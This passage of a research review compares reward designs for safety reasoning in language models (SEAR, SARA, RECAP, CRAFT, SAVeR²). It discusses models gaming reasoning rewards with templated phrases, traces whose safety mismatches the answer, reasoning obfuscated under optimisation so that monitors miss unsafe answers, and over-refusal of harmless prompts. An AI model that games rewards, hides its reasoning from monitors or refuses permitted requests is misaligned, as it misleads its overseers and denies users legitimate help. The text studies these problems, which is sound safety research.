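These results rule out a fixed harmful script unrelated to the prompt. But the TARS model and the starting model scored about as well as SEAR, so if their reasoning is only a formality, this test cannot show that SEAR's is more than that.

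A trace can pass the identification test just by repeating the user's topic, since ten randomly chosen prompts will mostly be about different subjects. The matching score that Wang and colleagues used for mutual information is similar and has the same limit. A harder test would be to tell a harmful request from a harmless one with nearly the same wording, as in XSTest's matched pairs.

The pre-fill results allow two interpretations of whether SEAR's reasoning affects its answers. Kim and Kumar take its safe answers after harmful openings as a sign that it has learned to explore a danger and recover. But a model whose answers did not depend on its reasoning could also refuse harmful requests after these openings. SEAR's reward permits this, because on harmful prompts the answer tokens earn the full score for any safe answer, whether or not it uses what the reasoning found.

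One sample response, to a request for help with blackmail, fits either interpretation. SEAR's trace alternates between following the request and noting that it is illegal. The answer opens with a familiar refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and then suggests where a victim of blackmail could find support. This suggestion is specific to the request, but a model could make it from the prompt alone.

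A direct test would be to edit the reasoning on ambiguous harmless prompts and check whether the decision changes. If SEAR complied more often because its reasoning identified a request as harmless, removing that part of the trace should restore some refusals. If nothing changed, the lower over-refusal would have to come from another effect of training, such as a better initial reading of the prompt. Kim and colleagues found a hint of such an effect in TARS, whose internal representations already separated attacks from safe prompts before any reasoning.

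### How reliable is the score for reasoning?

The reasoning reward depends on the Moderation API recognising harm in reasoning traces, a task for which it is poorly suited. Li and colleagues tested it on 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces that three safety experts had labelled. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the tool flags. A perfect tool would score 100.

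| Source of the text | F1 on answers | F1 on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Grok 3 | 57.9 | 52.3 |

Li and colleagues found that moderation tools often miss a harmful step when the trace ends safely. SEAR is intended to produce this kind of trace, which explores a danger and then reaches a safe conclusion. The API might give such a trace a low score and give the full 0.3 to a cruder one full of recognisable threats. Training would then favour harmful vocabulary over careful thought about how someone could misuse an answer.

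The F1 scores depend on the threshold at which the API flags a text, whereas SEAR uses the rating itself, so the scores do not show how serious this is. The API could miss many harmful traces at its usual threshold and still rank most pairs of traces correctly. The signal was of some use, since Kim and Kumar did get more harmful reasoning from the reward, and Gemini rated that reasoning as relevant to the prompts. A second judge not used in training could show whether the traces had become more harmful in substance or only in the API's rating.

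Kim and Kumar acknowledge that exploring the most harmful path may not be the best way to reduce over-refusal. On an ambiguous request, listing the innocent explanations might help more. Their reward design would allow this, because one could change the reasoning score without changing the answer score. Listing innocent explanations would also avoid a problem with SEAR, where a user who can read the trace may find harmful details there even though the answer is safe.

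### Exploration within a trace and exploration across rollouts

"Exploration" has two meanings in this work. For Kim and Kumar, a model explores when a single trace includes a dangerous reading before the answer. In research on entropy, a policy explores when it samples varied outputs for the same prompt, so that training can find better ones. A policy that always wrote a harmful trace and then a refusal, in almost the same words each time, would explore thoroughly in the first sense but hardly at all in the second.

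SEAR's reasoning reward could first raise entropy and then lower it. If 10% of the traces for a prompt explore the harmful reading, the entropy of the choice between exploring and not exploring is 0.33 nats. It peaks at 0.69 nats when half the traces explore that reading and falls back to 0.33 when 90% do. The reward can therefore preserve a rare kind of reasoning but later make it dominant. The filter prevents that dominance only for prompts whose answers have become equally safe.

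The answer reward does not protect variety either. A stock refusal and a careful redirection can both earn the full safety score, as they can under an outcome reward. Separate advantages might even make a stock refusal easier to learn, because it is safe after any trace and so does not have to depend on the trace's content.

Kim and Kumar report no entropy curve, so we cannot check any of these possibilities. Their training also used entropy bonuses, the largest of which applied to early answers to harmful prompts, where one would expect a stock refusal to take over. If SEAR's answers did stay varied, the bonuses could be the reason, and the process rewards could have contributed nothing.

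The results support the claim about exploration within a trace. In one small model, separate rewards made the reasoning more harmful, but the increase stayed bounded and the answers remained safe. With the plain sum, the answers also became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and over-refusal got worse. With the filtered sum, the reasoning became less harmful. SEAR also balanced safety and compliance somewhat better than the dense outcome model. The claim that process rewards prevent entropy collapse in safety training remains untested, although Kim and Kumar trained nearly all the models needed to test it. The missing test would run the dense outcome and process versions with the same filter and bonuses, and log the entropy of reasoning and answer tokens separately.

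## Rewarding safe reasoning and the cost to monitoring

Most methods that score reasoning do the opposite of SEAR and reward the trace for being safe. They aim to discourage a model from planning a crime in its trace, even if it then refuses to help, because a model that fails to notice the danger while reasoning may not refuse next time.

### What SARA counts as a fault

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) defines deceptive safety alignment as a mismatch between the safety of the reasoning and the safety of the answer. Usually the reasoning is unsafe and the answer is safe, but the definition also covers safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. The word "deceptive" overstates the evidence, which shows that the reasoning and the answer differ in safety, but not that the model intends to mislead anyone.

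To measure mismatches, a language model checks the trace one sentence at a time for a sentence that recognises the request as harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that notes the harm but continues planning does not qualify. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, then judges the whole trace and the answer. The trace counts as safe if it contains one qualifying sentence or if the classifier passes it. A trace that planned a burglary at length could therefore still count as safe if one sentence near the end refused the request as harmful.

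The table gives results for StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Recognition is the share of traces with a qualifying sentence. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary use, and the second is for traces that Zhou and colleagues forced to begin with both a promise of a detailed plan and 100 tokens of unsafe reasoning written by a small model.

| Model | Recognition (%) | Safe answers (%) | Mismatches (%) |
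|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 99.0 / 97.8 | 100 / 98.7 | 0 / 1.6 |
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1 / 52.1 | 99.4 / 97.4 | 5.8 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B | 90.7 / 53.4 | 99.4 / 87.9 | 2.6 / 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 49.8 / 39.3 | 53.0 / 50.2 | 23.6 / 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 65.8 / 32.9 | 61.0 / 53.7 | 26.2 / 25.6 |

Forced openings raised the mismatch rate for four of the five models. Gemma4-8B's recognition dropped by 37 points, but its share of safe answers dropped by only two points. The model evidently did not need to write down that a request was harmful in order to refuse it.

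Three people also labelled 100 responses from the 14-billion-parameter model, and the automatic verdict matched their majority in 92 cases. Automatic labelling had identified 13 cases of unsafe reasoning before a safe answer and five of safe reasoning before an unsafe one. The second kind of mismatch is therefore not negligible, although five cases are too few to estimate its frequency reliably.

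Zhou and colleagues blame the mismatches on rewards that score only the answer. As evidence, they report that models' internal states for harmful and harmless prompts are much farther apart where the answer begins than where the reasoning begins. But GPT-oss-20B shows the same jump, from 15 to 64 on their distance scale, and has almost no mismatches, so the jump alone cannot explain them. The researchers also obtained the answer state by making the model skip its reasoning, so the comparison leaves out any effect of the reasoning on the answer.

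### SARA's joint reward

SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment) is their remedy. On harmful prompts, its reward is

R = ½ × R_trace × R_early + ½ × R_answer.

R_trace and R_answer are a safety classifier's scores for the trace and the answer, each between 0 and 1. R_early is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first qualifying sentence. If no sentence qualifies, R_early is 0. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on how little the answer refuses.

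Suppose three rollouts for a harmful prompt have traces of ten sentences and perfectly safe answers. The scores for the traces are invented.

| Trace | R_trace | R_early | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger in its first sentence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | +1.40 |
| Explores the danger, then declines in its eighth sentence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.575 | −0.51 |
| Redirects the user without naming the danger | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.89 |

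An outcome reward would give all three an advantage of zero. SARA's reward scores them differently, but it is a dense outcome reward, so the safe answers in the lower two rows lose probability along with the reasoning.

The reward also uses a narrower definition of safe reasoning than the measurement does. Zhou and colleagues include a trace in which a user wants to tell people of other races not to speak to him, and the model steers him towards inclusion without stating that the request is harmful. This trace counts as safe in the measurement but would earn nothing for its reasoning in training.

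This design could encourage templated reasoning. The judge's instructions list "The prompt is trying to bypass safety rules, so I should not comply" as a qualifying sentence. A model could open its trace for every harmful prompt with those words and get the maximum R_early, although nothing in them depends on the particular request. The harmless prompts limit this because refusing them lowers the reward, but they do not make the reasoning about harmful prompts more specific. A model can also raise R_early by adding sentences after the qualifying sentence, which increases N.

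### Training recovery without scoring the reasoning

RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, does not score the reasoning. It grew out of an experiment on how strongly a model's reasoning influences its answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model gave safe answers to 35.9% of the StrongReject prompts. When it had to continue from 200 words of reasoning by a less safe model, the share fell to 20.8%. When the opening reasoning came from a safer model, the share rose to 63.6%.

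RECAP therefore starts some rollouts with another model's flawed reasoning and rewards the policy only for the final answer. The update excludes that model's tokens, so it teaches the policy how to continue after a flawed opening without directly making the policy more likely to write one.

Compared with DAPO on the same data, RECAP raised average scores on two models by 12.3% for direct harmful requests and 21.0% for jailbreaks. Helpfulness on prompts that test over-refusal rose by 7.8%. The trained models also stopped to reconsider their reasoning more often, but this is exploration within a trace and is only weak evidence about entropy. Self-ReSET (May 2026) also aims to make models recover from bad reasoning without scoring the reasoning.

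Borrowed openings add variety to training without a process reward, because the policy trains on reasoning it would seldom sample. But the openings the policy generates itself may stay as uniform as before.

Zhou and colleagues trained their own version of RECAP on the same 2,000 prompts as SARA. For both, they gave half of the prompts flawed openings. The table compares the two on DeepSeek-distilled models. The rows without forced openings use 500 harmful queries from SafeChain, another dataset.

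| Measure (%) | 8B, original | 8B, RECAP | 8B, SARA | 14B, original | 14B, RECAP | 14B, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, forced openings | 53.4 | 57.8 | 75.1 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 77.0 |
| Safe answers, forced openings | 87.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Recognition, no forced openings | 56.6 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 33.8 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Safe answers, no forced openings | 79.8 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 64.0 | 96.6 | 95.0 |
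| Compliance, hard OR-Bench | 67.6 | 67.0 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| Compliance, XSTest | 66.5 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.8 |

Models trained with SARA recognised harm more often in their reasoning traces, especially after forced openings on the smaller model, but their answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's in all four comparisons. Over-refusal fell sharply on the smaller model, even though SARA scores reasoning only on harmful prompts; the larger model had little over-refusal to begin with. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs and did not measure entropy or the diversity of the traces.

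Adding flawed openings to training improved the reasoning even when only the answer was rewarded. Under those rewards, recognition after forced openings rose from 51.8% to 57.8% on the smaller model and from 53.7% to 70.9% on the larger one. In ordinary use, however, adding them lowered SARA's recognition on the smaller model from 89.0% to 72.8%.

In another ablation on the smaller model, Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the overall safety of the trace. After forced openings, 99.4% of answers were safe, the same share as when only the answer was rewarded. Safer reasoning may have led to safer answers, but each rollout's score also applied to its answer tokens, so training directly reinforced the safe answers that tended to follow safe traces. A process reward applied only to the reasoning tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

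### Scoring hidden states as well as text

A judge that reads the trace can only assess what the model writes. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CRAFT, which instead scores a hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes internally at a token, taken from the last token of the trace.

Before reinforcement learning, CRAFT arranges these representations so that safe, unsafe and "rethink" traces fall into different regions. Rethink traces are not clearly harmful but need reconsideration. The three rewards below use z, the representation of a new trace; p, the safety score that a small learned component assigns to z; and P, a separate evaluator's probability that the answer is safe.

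| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hidden representation | α cos(z, safe) − β cos(z, unsafe) + γ cos(z, rethink) |
| Answer | 2P − 1 |
| Consistency | 1 − \|p − P\| |

The cosines measure how closely z points towards the centre of each region, and α, β and γ are weights. Suppose P is 0.95 but p is 0.2, as it might be for a refusal after unsafe reasoning. The answer reward is 0.9 and the consistency reward is 0.25. If p rises to 0.95, the consistency reward rises to 1. It would also be 1 if both scores were 0.1, so it encourages agreement between the scores, while the other two rewards encourage safety. GRPO receives a weighted sum of all three, which is another dense outcome reward.

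On JailbreakBench, CRAFT reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning from 0.69 to 0.17 and that of its answers from 0.37 to 0.06. With all three rewards, the score averaged 0.10 across reasoning and answers on two benchmarks. It was 0.28 without the answer reward, 0.35 without the hidden-representation reward, and 0.37 without the consistency reward. Removing the answer reward raised the score least, perhaps because the consistency reward also uses the answer's score.

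Luo and colleagues offer a proof that a policy at a local optimum of this reward cannot combine a safe answer with a hidden representation that scores as unsafe. The proof assumes that the policy can shift its representation slightly without changing the probability of any output. If the answer and representation were mismatched, such a shift would raise the consistency reward, so the policy could not be optimal. But the shift would also leave the policy's written reasoning unchanged. The proof therefore shows that two scores will agree, but it does not show whether the trace becomes safer.

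Training on safety data alone caused over-refusal, so they added harmless prompts. Their main benchmarks cover jailbreaks, mathematics and programming, so the effect of this addition on over-refusal is unknown. The main experiments do not measure entropy either. In a small model, the representations of rethink traces became less spread out after training and moved slightly towards the safe region. Ambiguous reasoning may have become more uniform, but less varied representations do not necessarily mean less varied text.

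### Teaching a fixed pattern of safety reasoning

SAVeR² scores text, and its four summed rewards make it the most detailed of these designs. Sun and colleagues have one model write guidelines for each prompt, listing what good reasoning should include, what harmful content to look for and what useful advice to expect. GPT-4o then scores the text against these guidelines. Because the guidelines are specific to each prompt, a generic reasoning trace should earn less reward. They also reduced the average error of GPT-4o's scores, measured against human scores, from 0.158 to 0.101.

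An earlier stage of the method has the opposite effect. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the model on 100 examples that follow a fixed order: assess the request, identify the danger, justify the judgement, refuse and redirect. The model therefore starts reinforcement learning with the same structure for every harmful prompt, although the content can vary.

On the Beyond Safe Answer benchmark, GRPO with a single safety score raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 71.8% to 98.8%, but raised its reasoning score only from 24.6 to 27.3. SAVeR² produced 98.9% safe answers and a reasoning score of 77.9. This is strong evidence that a single safety score can make answers safe while leaving the reasoning largely unchanged. SAVeR²'s advantage in reasoning was much smaller on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 30.6 with SAVeR² and 26.6 with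 GRPO. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, SAVeR² raised the reasoning score from 38.0 to 73.0, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

The reward for keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer mattered most in the ablations. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's defence success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 66.4%.

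Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal, which remained a weakness. Refusal rates on harmless prompts averaged 22.3%, ranging from 10% on XSTest to 39% on FalseReject. The FalseReject rate was this high even though the harmless training prompts came from FalseReject's own collection.

They tracked response length and the divergence between the trained and original models at each token, rather than entropy. Response length rose slightly during training. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general tasks. They interpret this as deep alignment, meaning a change that extends beyond the first few words of a refusal. A long template would also produce this result, because it would differ from the original model's text at every position.

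### Is harmful reasoning a fault or exploration?

SARA treats a harmful reasoning trace before a safe answer as a fault, while SEAR rewards it as exploration, and each position depends on the purpose of the trace.

If users receive the trace, harmful details in it do damage whatever the answer says. This objection to harmful reasoning holds however the model reaches its decisions. Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a model must detect harm in its own reasoning to refuse reliably. This claim justifies their reward only if the answer depends on that detection and rewarding a sentence about harm improves the detection as well as the wording. Results for RECAP on the 8-billion-parameter model count against such dependence. After forced openings, only 57.8% of its traces recognised the harm, but 99.4% of its answers were safe.

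Treating a harmful trace as exploration requires other assumptions: that outsiders cannot read the trace, that the answer uses what the model worked out there, and that the model reliably returns to safe reasoning. The RECAP experiment with borrowed openings shows that answers can depend heavily on the trace, which makes useful exploration possible but also risky.

The two designs conflict less than their descriptions suggest. SARA's measurement accepts a trace that explores a danger and then declines. Its reward mainly penalises delay, since every sentence before the trace recognises the danger lowers R_early. A trace that named the danger first and then considered how someone could misuse an answer would keep the full R_early, and would lose reward only if the classifier gave low scores to the later sentences. Neither group tested whether exploring after recognising the danger helps a model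 distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The objection from monitoring

Developers also read reasoning traces, or have other models read them, to detect misbehaviour. This works only while the traces reflect what the model is doing. If training scores the trace, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research has found that reasoning can become obfuscated under optimisation pressure.

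SARA's results cannot show whether this happened, because a learned phrase would raise the recognition rate as much as real recognition would. The rate can also be a poor guide to how safe a model's answers are, as one ablation shows. It compared two 8-billion-parameter models on SafeChain, one trained only on early recognition and the other only on safe answers. Both recognised harm in about 71% of traces, but the recognition-trained model gave unsafe answers 12.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the other. Some difference is unsurprising, since only one reward covered the answer, but the recognition rates did not reflect it.

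For a monitor, safe reasoning before an unsafe answer is the worse mismatch, because the trace gives no warning. Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer causes a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues report both kinds as a single mismatch rate for trained models. On SafeChain, the smaller model's rate was 3.7% with RECAP and 3.6% with SARA. Only 1.2% of RECAP's answers were unsafe, so at least 2.5 percentage points of its mismatch rate came from false alarms. With SARA, 4.6% of answers were unsafe, so all of its mismatches could have been safe reasoning before an unsafe answer.

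OpenAI avoids this kind of training pressure by hiding the chain of thought (the reasoning trace) from automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). Such a rule would exclude the reasoning rewards in SARA, SAVeR² and SEAR but allow RECAP, which scores only the answer. CRAFT's reward uses hidden representations rather than the text of the trace, but it could make those representations less reliable as another way to monitor a model. The rule removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that a grader would score highly, but training still affects the trace because an outcome reward applies the answer's score to every reasoning token.

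Defenders of process rewards can reply that only reasoning on safety prompts needs to be scored, so traces on other tasks would stay informative. The low divergence that Sun and colleagues found on general tasks partly supports this. But they measured it on ordinary mathematics, programming and knowledge tasks, and it does not show whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour.

Another possible defence is to check the results with judges that played no part in training. When Zhou and colleagues did this with two other models, SARA's lead over RECAP in recognition after forced openings was 15.3 and 18.2 points, close to the original 17.3. Luo and colleagues also confirmed their main pattern with a separate evaluator. These checks make it unlikely that the models merely exploited one judge's quirks, but they do not show that the reasoning is sincere, since a phrase that satisfies one judge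 may well satisfy another.

A designer could also reward agreement between the trace and something harder to fake than text, as CRAFT tries to do with hidden representations. The policy might still learn to satisfy the component that scores those representations, and CRAFT's ablations measure harmfulness, not whether a monitor can rely on the trace. SEAR suggests that a model has no reason to hide harmful thoughts if training rewards them. But a monitor would then have to distinguish real plans from harmful thoughts the model explores because training rewarded it for doing so, and the SEAR experiments measured safety, compliance and the relevance of the reasoning, not how well a monitor performs on such reasoning.

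A direct test would train two models on a task where they could misbehave, score the reasoning of only one, and compare how often a monitor reading their traces catches each model misbehaving. Zhou and colleagues did not run such a test, and the main experiments on CRAFT and SAVeR² do not include one. After forced openings, SARA's gain in recognition over RECAP was 17 points on the smaller model and six on the larger. Without forced openings, the gains were about two and five points, respectively. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much the reward weakens monitoring, which these experiments did not measure.
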